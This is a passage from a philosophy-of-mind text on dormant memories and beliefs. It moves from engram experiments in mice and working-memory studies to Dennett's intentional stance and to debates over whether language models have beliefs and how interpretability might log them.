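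The students with the category names did better on all nine lists, though on one short list the difference was negligible. The gap was largest for a list of 48 words from 48 different categories. Students recalled about 35 of these words with the names and about 16 without them. Both groups had heard the same list under the same conditions, and the experimenters hadn't told either group what the test would be like, so both should have had the same amount in memory when the test began. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that many of the missing words were *available*, meaning still stored, but not *accessible*, meaning that the students could not retrieve them with the cues they had.

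A student who reads "four-footed animals" might guess "cow" without remembering it from the list. Tulving and Pearlstone estimated the effect of such guesses from how often people name each word when given its category. On a list of 24 words in groups of four, students given the category names wrote an average of 3.1 more words than the others. Guessing should have made only about 0.16 of those extra words correct, but these students got 1.7 more words right.

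The category names helped students recall words from categories they would otherwise have missed, but didn't help them recall more words from each category they remembered. On lists with several words per category, students who remembered any words from a category remembered 2.32 on average, whether or not they had the names.

Even with the names, students missed about 13 of the 48 words. Those words may have been lost from memory, or the students may have needed a better cue. No number of failures can prove that a memory was unavailable, because a later attempt could succeed and prove that it was available.

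### Switching on a memory with light

In 1904 Richard Semon proposed that an experience makes lasting changes in particular neurons, and that reactivating those neurons brings the memory back. He called the change an engram, as *United states of amnesia* recounts. *How Does the Sparse Memory "Engram" Neurons Encode the Memory* describes how neuroscientists can now test the idea in mice. Neurons that have just been very active switch on a gene called *c-fos*. Researchers engineer mice so that neurons switching on this gene also produce a channel that responds to blue light, but only while the mouse's food contains no doxycycline, an antibiotic. They remove the antibiotic from the food, train the mouse, and then add the antibiotic again. The neurons that were active around the time of the training now have the channel, and blue light makes them fire again.

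In the usual training, a mouse receives electric shocks to its feet in a particular chamber. If it remembers, it freezes when it returns there. Mice also freeze in an unrelated chamber when researchers shine light on the tagged neurons.

A mouse that fails to freeze may have stored nothing, or it may have stored something it can't recall. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* credits Susumu Tonegawa's group at MIT with finding a way to tell these cases apart. In an experiment published in 2015, the group trained mice and immediately injected some of them with anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making the proteins they need to stabilise a new memory. A day after training, the drugged mice froze much less in the training chamber than mice injected with salt water. Two days after training, the group put both sets of mice in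 a different chamber for 12 minutes and switched the light on or off every three minutes. Both sets froze equally while the light was on, and neither froze while it was off. Three days after training, back in the training chamber without the light, the drugged mice were still amnesic.

The light itself does not frighten mice, since those that had been in the chamber without shocks didn't freeze when it came on. Another test makes it hard to believe that the tagged neurons stored only a general fear. The group tagged neurons that were active while mice explored a harmless chamber, gave some of the mice the drug, and later shocked all of them elsewhere while shining light on those neurons. Both drugged and undrugged mice then froze in the harmless chamber but not in another one.

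In undrugged mice, the tagged neurons had stronger connections and more dendritic spines, the tiny outgrowths through which neurons receive signals, than their neighbours. In the drugged mice they had neither, but tagged neurons in one part of the hippocampus, a region that animals need for memories of places and events, still connected preferentially to tagged neurons in the next part. The group proposed that this pattern of connections stores the memory and that the added strength lets ordinary cues retrieve it. If so, a memory's availability and its accessibility depend on different physical changes. In *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia*, Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues (2018) called traces that light can activate in amnesic animals "silent engrams".

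### Alzheimer's disease and forgotten infancy

In *Memory retrieval by activating engram cells in mouse models of early Alzheimer's*, Roy, Arons and colleagues (2016) looked for a similar failure of access in mice with genes that cause Alzheimer's-like damage. At seven months old, these mice remembered the shocks normally after an hour but not after a day. When the experimenters shone light on the tagged neurons, the mice froze as much as healthy ones, but they again failed to remember when they were put back in the training chamber, even after several rounds of light.

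The team then used rapid pulses of light to strengthen the connections leading into the tagged neurons. The neurons recovered their lost spines, and the mice began to freeze in the training chamber without any light. Healthy mice in these experiments froze for about 49% of the test, and untreated Alzheimer's mice froze for about 20% of a related test. Treated mice lost much of the benefit if the experimenters killed the tagged neurons. Strengthening a much broader set of connections didn't help, which suggests that these mice needed a route to one particular trace rather than more activity in general.

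Other researchers doubted how far this applies to people. On Alzforum, a news site about Alzheimer's research, a scientist at Japan's RIKEN Center for Brain Science objected that patients with early Alzheimer's have already begun to lose neurons, so these mice do not model their condition. Zakaib's *Memory Retrieval, Not Storage, Hinders Mouse Models of Alzheimer's* reported another researcher's suggestion that the mice may store the memory weakly and need strong stimulation to retrieve it. A weak memory that only a laser can revive might be partly lost from storage as well as hard to access.

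In *Chemogenetic manipulation of learning‐tagged neurons is sufficient to rescue progressive memory deficits*, Guglielmo, Di Nardo and colleagues (2025) later reported that memory also recovered in a different strain of Alzheimer's mice when they activated the tagged neurons with a drug instead of light. Neighbouring cells may block the recall of older memories. *Progressive remote memory decline coincides with parvalbumin interneuron hyperexcitability* links the loss of these memories to stronger inhibition of the engram neurons in the cortex. Healthy forgetting may also leave a trace. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, researchers shocked mice at 17 days old, an age whose memories mice normally lose. When the mice were 63 days old, shining light on the tagged neurons made the mice freeze.

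*Engram cell vulnerability in neurodegeneration* points out a weakness in all these studies. Stimulating the tagged neurons also changes how the surrounding ones behave, so the improvement can't be due to the engram alone. The mice that received no shocks are a partial control for this, because the light affected their brains too and they did not freeze. But they don't show how much of the improvement the engram causes by itself.

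An unused trace also changes over time, so the image of memory as a warehouse is misleading. The hippocampus keeps adding new neurons in adulthood, and the studies collected in *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* suggest that this gradually makes engrams less specific. A mouse that once feared one chamber comes to fear similar chambers too. When researchers stopped new neurons from growing, the memories stayed precise.

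### Keeping two things in mind

The mouse experiments concern memories that were at least a day old. People also keep things in mind for a few seconds, such as a gate number on the way to a plane, and neuroscientists long assumed that some neurons must keep firing the whole time. In 2008, Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks proposed that a burst of firing could instead leave a record in the connections between neurons. When a neuron fires, some of its connections become more effective for up to several seconds. A later burst of any kind would then bring back the original pattern, because activity would spread most easily through the strengthened connections.

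If the extra strength *s* fades exponentially, then

s(t) = s₀ e^(−t/τ)

where s₀ is its value when the firing stops and τ sets how fast it fades. With τ at 1.5 seconds, only about 14% is left after three seconds. Someone who had to remember the gate number for a minute would need further bursts to renew it, so the neurons would be silent for stretches but not throughout.

*Reactivation of Latent Working Memories with Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* (Rose, LaRocque and colleagues, 2016) tested this in people. Volunteers saw two items from different categories, such as a face and a word. A cue showed which item they would be tested on first. After that test, a second cue picked one of the two items for another test, with equal probability, so volunteers had to remember the other item during the first test. The researchers trained a classifier, much like the probes used on neural networks,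 to identify from brain activity which categories a volunteer was remembering.

After the first cue, the classifier continued to detect the cued category, but its evidence for the uncued one fell to the level for a category that hadn't appeared. If the second cue selected the previously uncued item, the evidence returned and volunteers answered accurately. In a second experiment, the researchers gave a single magnetic pulse to the scalp two to three seconds after the first cue, and the classifier briefly detected the uncued item again. This result was 3.64 times as likely if the pulse had an effect as if it had none, which is only moderate evidence. In a third experiment, the ratio was stronger, at 9.8. The researchers also gave pulses after the second cue, when volunteers no longer needed the uncued item, and the classifier did not detect it again.

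The classifier detected only categories, so the pulse might have revived a general readiness for faces rather than the memory of a particular face. A fourth experiment tested this by sometimes showing the neglected item when volunteers were supposed to accept only the cued one. They wrongly accepted it more often after a pulse, which suggests that the pulse had affected their memory of the item itself.

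A classifier's failure to find a memory doesn't prove that the neurons are silent, though, because their activity may be too weak to detect. Researchers had reported a similar revival when they flashed a meaningless image, or "ping", in front of volunteers, but *Pinging the brain with visual impulses* argues that the memories in those studies were electrically active all along. The flash could have made the recording less noisy without changing the memory. Suppose two memories produce signals that differ by 0.2 units on average, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1 unit. A classifier choosing between them would be right 54% of the time, which is close to chance. If the flash cut the standard deviation to 0.25 units, the classifier would be right 66% of the time with the same signals.

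That argument is about flashes, not magnetic pulses, but it weakens any inference that because a signal reappeared, nothing was there before. Other evidence favours continuous firing, at least for some memories. *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* cites findings that animals and people make more errors on trials where the firing is weaker. *Neural mechanisms of attending to items in working memory* proposes that firing maintains the item a person is attending to, while changed connections hold the rest. This would explain why there is evidence for both views, although weak activity could still be maintaining the unattended items.

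The dispute also affects where we draw the line between occurrent and dormant states. If the compromise is right, a volunteer's memory of the face becomes dormant when she turns to the word and active again a few seconds later. Gertler, who restricts the mind to occurrent states, would have to say that the face leaves the volunteer's mind and returns during a short task that we would normally describe as keeping two things in mind. Gertler could accept this, but it's a serious drawback for a view meant to capture what is special about thinking. If the neurons are only firing weakly, she can avoid this conclusion by saying that the memory is occurrent but unattended.

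*A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* reports that people who said they hadn't seen a target square still did better than chance when they later had to say where it had been. The researchers found no related brain activity after about one second. As with blindsight, people may have denied seeing the square out of caution, even if they had some experience of it. If their denials were accurate, a stored state can guide an answer without having begun as a conscious thought.

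### Does remembering require a trace?

C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher argued in 1966 that remembering requires a trace. They reached this view by analysing what we mean by "remember", not by looking at brains. They imagined a painter who sets out to paint an invented scene. His picture matches, in detail, a scene he saw as a child. He thinks he made it up, but Martin and Deutscher held that he is remembering it.

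James would have denied that the painter remembers the scene, because the painter does not place it in his own past. But the painting matches the scene, and the natural explanation is that seeing the scene left something in him that later shaped the picture. If the match were a coincidence, he would be imagining, however accurate the painting was.

A person can also picture a past experience partly because she had it, yet not remember it. Suppose the woman who learned about Lima describes the lesson to a friend, then loses all memory of it in an accident. The friend later tells her about the teacher pointing at the map, and she pictures the scene. The lesson has caused her to picture it, by way of the friend, but she has learned about it afresh and doesn't remember it. Martin and Deutscher therefore required that the experience produce the later representation through a trace that persists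 in the person and carries the content of the experience.

Kourken Michaelian denies this. On his view, called simulationism, remembering an event is a way of imagining it, using a properly working system whose function is to represent the person's own past. The system may draw on many sources. The woman might picture her teacher at the map by combining what she knows about the teacher, the classroom and geography lessons in general. If the result is accurate, Michaelian can count it as remembering even if nothing has survived from that lesson.

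He denies only that remembering needs a trace of the event, so the mouse experiments, which show that some memories do depend on one, don't refute him. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* notes that mice freeze less when researchers silence tagged neurons during a test. The gradual loss of detail in unused engrams fits simulationism better, because an old memory may contain little that is specific to one event, and the rememberer may have to fill in a good deal.

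Having a trace isn't enough for remembering either. The mice that froze in the harmless chamber had a trace of the chamber and a trace of being shocked, but nobody had shocked them there. Whether the painter is remembering depends on accuracy as well as on causes.

Michaelian's theory is about remembering events, so it mostly doesn't apply to the sleeping woman's knowledge of Lima. Even a simulationist must accept that she retained something, since otherwise we couldn't explain why she says "Lima" in the morning and not "Quito".

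### From a trace to a state of mind

James guessed that a structure of connections persists between recollections, and the engram research suggests he was roughly right. But the research doesn't show that retention is non-mental, as he claimed. He based that claim on his view that everything mental is conscious, which nobody can test by examining connections between neurons.

Philosophers could accept the same recordings from the drugged mice's neurons and still disagree about whether the mice remember the training chamber. The day after training, shining blue light on certain neurons would make such a mouse freeze, but the chamber itself has little effect on it. A representationalist can say that the mouse still has the memory but can't retrieve it. A dispositionalist will say that it has lost most of what remembering the chamber amounts to, because it no longer behaves like a mouse that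 remembers in any situation a mouse would normally meet. Searle could call the memory blocked, if mice are conscious, and Gertler would say that it isn't part of the mouse's mind until the light comes on.

The neurons' specificity isn't enough to show that the dormant memory is a mental state. They are connected with one chamber and no other, so they seem to be about it. But the woman's cat allergy is specific too, since exposure to cats caused it and she reacts to cats and not to tulips. If any lasting, specific effect of past experience counted as a mental state, her immune system would have many mental states.

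A better argument that stored memories belong to psychology is that neuroscientists have to identify an engram by the experience it came from. They can't identify it by its shape or chemistry, because its neurons look much like others that were active during other experiences. This gives the idea some support, but the link to the experience may only be a fact about the engram's history. We also identify a scar as the one from the bicycle accident, even though the scar isn't about the accident.

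Unlike a scar, an engram can guide behavior. When active, it makes the mouse act in a way that suits the chamber where it was shocked, and in undrugged mice the sight and smell of that chamber are enough to activate it. A functionalist will say that this capacity makes the engram a memory in the full sense even while it is inactive. Mill, who counted only feelings as mental phenomena, would have called it a state of the mouse's body until the mouse felt something.

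## When does predicting a system as a believer justify calling it one?

Neuroscientists had to look inside the mouse to find its engrams, but Daniel Dennett thought we could tell whether something has beliefs from its behavior. He proposed treating it as a rational agent, predicting what it will do and seeing how often we are right.

### Three ways to predict a chess program

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett 1971) asked how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. She could take the *physical stance* and use the machine's physical state and the laws of nature to work out what will happen in its circuits until it prints a move. This would work in principle, but nobody could do the calculations. We mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, for example to predict that an unplugged computer will do nothing.

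She could instead take the *design stance*, assuming that the computer will work as its designers intended and using its program to work out its move. If she takes the *intentional stance*, she doesn't need to know the program either. She assumes that the computer wants to win, has information about the rules and the position, and is rational. Then she looks for the best move and expects the computer to play it.

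Dennett said that the best chess computers of the time were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent's best hope was to treat the machine much like a human player and expect it to make the best move. Her predictions would fail if the program had a weakness or if she misjudged the best move, but no other method was manageable.

At this point Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, and he said that this did not mean it really had them. Someone who preferred to speak of "belief-analogues" would make the same predictions. But he did insist that the computer must possess its information in a stronger sense than just storing it. A sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but can't read English possesses its information only in a weak sense, because he can't use it to make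 decisions.

Ten years later, Dennett (1981) went much further in *True Believers*, claiming that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". To use the strategy, he explained, we credit the system with believing the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. We also credit it with the desires it ought to have, which for people begin with such things as survival, food and comfort. We then expect it to act in ways that would satisfy those desires if its beliefs were true.

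The woman who learned about Lima at school has business with the Peruvian government, so we predict that she will fly to Lima. The prediction is as good while she is asleep as when she is awake, so Dennett can say that she still believes Lima is the capital while she sleeps. He can say this without describing what is in her head at the time. On his account, her belief is a fact about the pattern in what she does and would do, and the engram is part of the explanation of that pattern.

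### The thermostat

Dennett was happy to apply the strategy widely. He said that a clam that believes there is danger will not open its shell until something convinces it otherwise, and that a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe the room has reached the temperature it wants. He advised people who live where spring storms come late to plant apple varieties that are slow to conclude that it is spring. An electrician told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but can sometimes be tricked into taking a worse one.

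If lightning counts as a believer, the word "believer" has little use. Dennett's definition partly avoids this problem because it requires that we can predict the system "reliably and voluminously". Treating lightning or a thermostat as a believer yields very few predictions. A thermostat would have one desire and perhaps two beliefs, that the room is too cold and that it is warm enough, and it couldn't combine them with anything else.

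Treating the thermostat as a believer lets us make only a few predictions, and we can already make all of them if we know that it turns the boiler off at 20 degrees. The chess player had a better reason to take the intentional stance, because she had no other workable method of prediction.

Jonathan Bennett proposed a related test, the unity condition, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many different sensations. Bennett doubted that physiologists would find anything common to these activities but absent from the rest of the animal's behavior. We can group them by saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. By this test, saying that a thermostat wants something adds nothing, since one mechanism explains every movement of its switch. A chess program passes more easily because it makes very different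 moves for the same purpose.

If we may call the chess program a believer only because we can't predict its moves from physics, a being that could do all the calculations might have no reason to call *us* believers. Dennett therefore needed to show that such a being would be missing something real.

### Stripes in 900 dots

Dennett tried to show this in *Real Patterns* (1991), using pictures made of black and white dots. Each picture has ten rows of ninety dots, and each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, starting with black, which makes five black bars. He then had a computer add different amounts of random noise to the pictures.

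A sender can transmit any picture made of 900 black and white dots by giving the colour of each dot, which takes 900 bits. If the picture has stripes, the sender can instead give the rule for the stripes and a list of the exceptions, which can take fewer bits. Dennett said that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list.

Suppose each dot independently has a probability *p* of being the wrong colour. With the most efficient code, the average number of bits needed to describe the exceptions is

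900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

The rule for the stripes adds a small fixed cost. For the noise levels in Dennett's pictures, the formula gives these figures:

| Chance that a dot is wrong | Wrong dots, on average | Bits for the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 |
| 33% | 297 | 823 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 |

At 50% noise, each dot is as likely to be wrong as right, so knowing about the stripes doesn't shorten the description. A description that uses the stripes must also state the rule for them, which makes it slightly longer than the dot-by-dot list. Dennett made his noisiest picture with the same program as the others, but he denied that it still contained a hidden pattern.

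The figures depend on a good code. Identifying one dot out of 900 takes 10 bits, so a plain list of 90 exceptions would take 900 bits and save nothing. The best code needs less than half of that. Dennett allowed for this by saying that a pattern is real if a shorter description exists, whether or not anyone can find it. Tyler Millhouse's test with a picture of a checkerboard, shown on the website Geometry Matters, gave similar results with real computer files. Each file was 65 KB uncompressed. Compression reduced the cleanest picture to 1 KB but did not shrink the noisiest.

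If we had a complete record of what the woman says and does about Peru over several years, we could shorten it a great deal by saying that she believes Lima is the capital, wants various things and acts accordingly, and then listing the exceptions. One exception might be an evening when she was tired and said "Bogotá". A few slips like this would not count against her having the belief, just as a few wrong dots don't remove the stripes. If she named Lima no more often than chance, mentioning the belief would not shorten the record. There is no sharp line between these two cases, which fits the student who slowly forgets whom Mengzi debated.

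The comparison is limited, partly because nobody knows how to count the bits in a person's life, so we can't say whether someone stops believing at 10% noise or at 30%. Showing that a pattern is real also doesn't show that it is a pattern of *belief*, since the stripes are real and so is the regularity in when a thermostat turns the boiler off. To call a real pattern a belief, we also need to show that describing the system as a rational agent captures something that simpler descriptions leave out.

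### The same pattern from different causes

Jerry Fodor thought that when we predict people well, we are seeing a blurred outline of something clear-cut inside them, sentences in a language of thought. Dennett's striped pictures were like that, because his program drew perfect stripes and then spoiled them. But he also made stripes in nearly the opposite way. He started with vague dark bands, made by scattering black dots most thickly around five evenly spaced positions. He then repeatedly picked three neighbouring dots at random and gave all three the colour of the majority. After many rounds the bands had fairly sharp edges, although no step contained a rule for making stripes.

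Dennett believed that people's behaviour might be like this second set of pictures. He thought we credit one another with such definite beliefs partly because we have to express them in words. He pointed out in *True Believers* that someone who says he would like some baked beans doesn't have a particular number in mind, but if waiters always asked how many, he would learn to name one. This matters for language models because nearly all the evidence about what a chatbot believes consists of sentences, which may be much more definite than whatever produces them.

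His other example was the Game of Life, in which a grid of cells changes in steps according to one rule. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours switched on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is switched on, and every other cell is switched off. In principle, someone could arrange about ten trillion cells into a computer that plays chess against itself. An observer could predict the state of every cell at any future step by applying the rule. Another observer who realised that the cells were playing chess could predict much of what happened in a tiny fraction of the time by looking for good moves.

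The example shows that a high-level account of a system can be useful even when a complete low-level account exists. However, it doesn't quite fit the definition of a real pattern. The rule and the starting position already describe the grid's whole history exactly, and adding chess terms would not shorten that description. The second observer does less computation but makes some errors. Dennett needs to count reductions in computation as well, and then it matters more who is making the predictions and how much computation they can do.

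### A machine that looks up every answer

Ned Block imagined a machine that converses as well as a person but works in a way that seems to rule out thought. Its builders have listed every sensible conversation that could fit within a limited time. When a person types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. We could predict its answers by treating it as an intelligent person who knows the capital of Peru, even though it only looks up its replies in a list.

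One reply is that nobody could build Block's machine. If a person can make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each turn, there are 10⁸¹ ways to fill 27 turns, and the visible universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. So any real machine that converses well must produce its answers from something far more compact than a list of conversations. This is good reason to think that a language model, whose file fits on ordinary disks, isn't Block's machine.

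Dennett said that to be a believer *is* to be predictable as one, so even an impossible machine is a counterexample to his definition if we can coherently imagine it being predictable in this way but having no beliefs. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel writes that anyone who shares Dennett's view must accept that something made of solid balsa wood would believe that plaid dungarees are hideous if it always behaved exactly like a person who believes this. Schwitzgebel's own theory avoids this result by also requiring dispositions to have conscious experiences.

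A functionalist can instead avoid it by looking at how the machine produces its answers. When the woman says that the embassy is in Lima and then books a flight there, the same stored belief helps explain both actions. Block's machine has no single state that plays this role. It stores the line about the embassy and the line about the flight as separate entries, and an engineer could delete one without affecting the other.

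In another imagined case, a human-looking puppet contains only motors, cameras and a radio, and an operator in another city decides its every movement. We can predict the puppet very well by treating it as a rational agent, yet the beliefs seem to be the operator's. Dennett's defenders can answer that the believer is the operator, or the operator together with the puppet. If the radio fails, the puppet collapses while the operator goes on acting on the same beliefs. This is a good answer, but it requires Dennett's defenders to concede that we sometimes have to know where behaviour comes from before we can say whose beliefs it reveals.

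Language models resemble the puppet in that their words come from human writers, but nobody decides what a model will print when a user asks about Peru.

### Is belief only a useful fiction?

If beliefs are patterns that we find helpful to look for, critics may suspect that they are only convenient inventions. Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity, and was amused that philosophers objected to the comparison for opposite reasons. Peter Smith argued that centres of gravity are only useful simplifications, while Fred Dretske argued that they are real.

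Dennett argued that some abstract objects are worth positing because they help us make predictions. His "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost, is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but nobody can predict anything with it. He also noted that people have got rich by selling the patterns astrologers claim to find in human affairs, but never by betting on them. By contrast, we constantly rely on predictions based on one another's beliefs, and those predictions are usually right.

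He also held that beliefs have effects. A sign saying "Free Lunch" draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and the sign's meaning explains the difference better than its colour or lettering. People act differently if we change what they will believe when they read the sign.

The charge has more force against what Dennett said about rival interpretations. Suppose Brown and Jones each predict what a woman called Ella will do by attributing beliefs to her. Both do well over the years, but they attribute different beliefs, and each dismisses his own failures as noise. Dennett thought there might be no further fact about which man was right about her beliefs, even if they disagreed about something as serious as whether she would kill herself. Anyone who thinks Ella has a definite view will find this hard to accept. But Dennett said this possibility depends on Fodor being wrong. If Ella's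 brain contained distinct representations that produced her behaviour, they could show that Brown was right and Jones was merely lucky.

### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel has proposed a way to talk about language models without first settling whether they are conscious. On his dispositionalist theory, something without any experiences is at best an in-between case of a believer. He therefore introduces *belief\**, which requires the right dispositions to behave and to draw inferences but nothing conscious. A language model believes* that Lima is the capital of Peru if it meets five loose conditions:

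- It consistently gives Lima as the answer when someone asks.
- It often says so, or writes accordingly, when the fact bears on another subject.
- It rarely denies the fact or its obvious consequences, or claims not to know.
- When the fact and its other beliefs* plainly imply something relevant, it usually states the implication or enters a state that makes stating it easier later.
- These dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives contrary evidence.

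The conditions concern what the model *would* do, so it can meet them while it is writing a pancake recipe.

One correct answer is not enough for a belief*. In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, said that element 27 was iron, then listed element 27 as cobalt and concluded that the answer was cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5's answers sometimes favored waffles over eggs and sometimes the reverse. Schwitzgebel concluded that these models probably had no beliefs* on either matter, although their answers were consistent enough about Paris being the capital of France. Both models are old now, and newer ones may do better on manganese, but the method of testing remains useful.

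Schwitzgebel expects robots to increase the need for such talk. Suppose a nursing robot leaves some pills in a drawer, and somebody moves them while it is away. When the pills are next due, the robot returns to the drawer, finds them gone and asks whether anyone has moved them. We would naturally say that it thought the pills were still there. He predicts that people will stop bothering with the asterisk, and that the meaning of "belief" will gradually change.

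Krzysztof Posłajko thinks our ordinary concept of belief is already misleading. As Schwitzgebel presents his 2024 book *Unreal Beliefs*, Posłajko holds that people ordinarily take beliefs to be stored inner states that cause behaviour. If no such states exist as a natural kind, he thinks we should revise the concept, though we can still make true and useful statements about what people believe. Schwitzgebel replies that people do talk as if beliefs were stored causes, but they would also credit an alien like Rudolfo, the tax lawyer, with beliefs. Saying that someone flew to Lima *because* she believed it was the capital doesn't show that beliefs are stored causes, since we also say that a glass broke because it was fragile.

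Schwitzgebel and Posłajko are close in practice, and Schwitzgebel suggests that Posłajko should welcome belief*. Their disagreement matters more for language models than for people. If the ordinary concept of belief includes stored inner causes, anyone who says without an asterisk that a model believes something is claiming that it has such causes, and successful prediction alone does not establish that.

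### Are language models minimal believers?

Shevlin's *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) compares three attitudes to claims that language models have beliefs. Some people regard the models as *mindless machines* and think such claims are both false and inappropriate. Others regard them as *mere roleplayers*, whose beliefs we may talk about as we talk about those of fictional characters. Shevlin is most sympathetic to treating them as *minimal cognitive agents*, which may have beliefs and desires of a limited kind but perhaps little else.

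A common argument for the first attitude is that a language model only predicts the next word, so we don't need beliefs to explain what it does. Shevlin answers with the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of explanation, which are the task a system performs, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Describing a model as multiplying numbers doesn't by itself show that it has no beliefs, just as explaining how nerve cells detect heat doesn't show that nobody ever feels warm. The chess player in the Game of Life supports the same point.

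Inner workings still matter for some mental states. People with aphantasia report little or no mental imagery, but they can do many tasks that other people do by picturing things, such as judging whether one shape is a rotated copy of another. We say they do these tasks without imagery, not that they have a different kind of imagery. Shevlin calls states like imagery *deep*, because the way a system works can disqualify it from having them. He thinks belief and desire are comparatively *shallow*, while pain and nausea are deep. This seems right about how most people use the words, though Fodor and other representationalists would say belief is deep too.

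Shevlin also considers an argument that chatbots have inner states like beliefs. Fodor reasoned that we can predict people so well by attributing beliefs to them because they really have such states. If we can predict chatbots equally well this way, perhaps they have them too. The argument is weaker for chatbots because they learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who had beliefs, which could explain why their words fit the pattern of belief. Dennett's second set of striped pictures also shows that similar patterns can come from different processes.

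Predicting a model's behavior well also doesn't require assuming that its statements are true. When Anthropic had a version of Claude run a vending business in its offices, the model wrote that it would deliver goods in person. Anyone who predicted a delivery on that basis would have been wrong, because the model had no body.

The chess computer creates a problem for Shevlin's own preferred view, because its behaviour can also be predicted by treating it as an agent. He replies that its "beliefs" concern only chess, while a language model has belief-like states on almost every subject and can combine them. The reply depends on the combining, since the sheikh's encyclopaedia also covers many subjects. Shevlin suggests measuring belief along several scales, such as how well a state responds to evidence, how freely it enters into inferences and how much feeling goes with it. A model could score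 high on some and low on others. He deliberately leaves aside whether a model's states are conscious or are really about anything, so a philosopher who requires either could accept nearly all of his argument and still deny that models have beliefs.

### Does the word "belief" claim too much?

Interpretivism is the view that a system has a belief if ascribing that belief lets us make sense of and predict its behaviour. DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, argues that this view ascribes far too many mental states to machines. Interpretivists would have to say that the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess, that Claude wants to answer questions, and that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to find dust. DeVita thinks that words like "knows" and "wants" imply the psychology and brain states of living things, which machines lack.

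The warning is reasonable where a word has rich associations. DeVita's main example is a study in which Anthropic researchers reported that Claude had "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on those of people in emotional states. There is no agreed theory of emotion, so readers may take the phrase to mean different things. Given Shevlin's distinction, the warning seems weaker for belief. Most people who say that the woman believes something about Lima know nothing about her neurons and are probably not making a claim about them. Schwitzgebel adds that if we reserved "belief" for creatures built like us, we would soon need another word for what they share with other creatures that think and act in the same way, and the new word would be more useful.

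DeVita also rejects David Chalmers's compromise, which is to say that a model has *quasi-beliefs*. These explain its behaviour as beliefs would but need not be genuine beliefs. DeVita finds such explanations hollow and worries that they could overlook states in a model that have no human counterpart. The second objection is better, because researchers who look only for whatever resembles human belief may miss much of what produces a model's answers.

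As an alternative, DeVita proposes "cognitive graphs", which describe a model's states without psychological words. A model is in a *K-state*, the counterpart of knowing, when it takes a query, finds the relevant part of its information base and returns a single true answer. In a *B-state*, the counterpart of believing, it also attaches a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. For a query about the colour of the sky, a model in a K-state would return "blue", while one in a B-state might return "probably blue". In a *D-state*, the counterpart of desiring, a model ranks the possible answers by some goal and returns the highest.

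These definitions avoid the word "belief", but they still apply to too many systems. Block's machine takes a query, searches its list and returns an answer, so it would be in K-states, and so would a computerised library catalogue. To tell a language model apart from either, DeVita would have to say more about how the model holds its information and how one piece of it contributes to many different answers.

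## Where would a neural network keep a belief it is not using?

A language model's file contains only weights, so nobody can point to a line in it that reads "Lima is the capital of Peru". The weights that help produce the answer "Lima" also help the model conjugate verbs and write recipes.

Information about Lima can be stored, active or reportable in a model. It is *stored* if the weights would lead the model to answer "Lima" when asked for Peru's capital. It is *active* if it is in the activations the network is computing now. Active information is also *reportable* if the model can put it into words when asked what it is processing. These states resemble dormant, active unconscious and conscious beliefs, respectively, but none of the matches is exact.

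Stored information is harder to equate with a dormant belief once the network is running. The brain tissue that holds the sleeper's memory of Lima may be inactive all night, but in the simplest designs the program uses every weight for every token, so it uses the weights behind "Lima" even while the model writes a pancake recipe. The fact about Lima can then be dormant only in the sense that it makes no difference to the recipe. Researchers could test this by editing the weights until the model named Cusco as the capital and checking whether it still wrote the same recipe.

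### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that researchers try to build a system that logs a network's propositional attitudes over time. On his account, a network would have its occurrent attitudes in its activations and its dispositional attitudes in its weights. His example of a dispositional attitude was the belief he has while asleep that Paris is the capital of France.

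A log of this kind would have to record more than which concepts are active. If "kill" and "humans" are both active in a network, the network may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. The log would also have to record the attitude, because a system can represent a war as something that has happened, as something to bring about, or as a supposition to reason from. Chalmers gave a short example of such a log for a chess program. The program has the goal of winning, has a credence of 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it.

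Chalmers traced the idea to a problem that David Lewis set in 1974, which was to work out what a man believes, desires and means from all the physical facts about him. Nobody has all the physical facts about a person. Researchers can get nearly all the computational facts about a network, but they lack a theory for inferring attitudes, such as beliefs and desires, from those facts. Chalmers thought such a theory would probably have to consider both what a state correlates with and what the system uses it for. He also suggested that researchers could log "generalized" attitudes, which even a thermostat might have, and so avoid arguing about whether the system has a mind. Even a complete log of these attitudes would not settle whether any of them was a belief in the ordinary sense.

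Chalmers noted that a full log of a system's dispositional attitudes might be infinitely long, because a system that believes *p* arguably also has a dispositional belief in "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. He proposed limiting the log to occurrent attitudes or to the most significant ones, or letting researchers query it.

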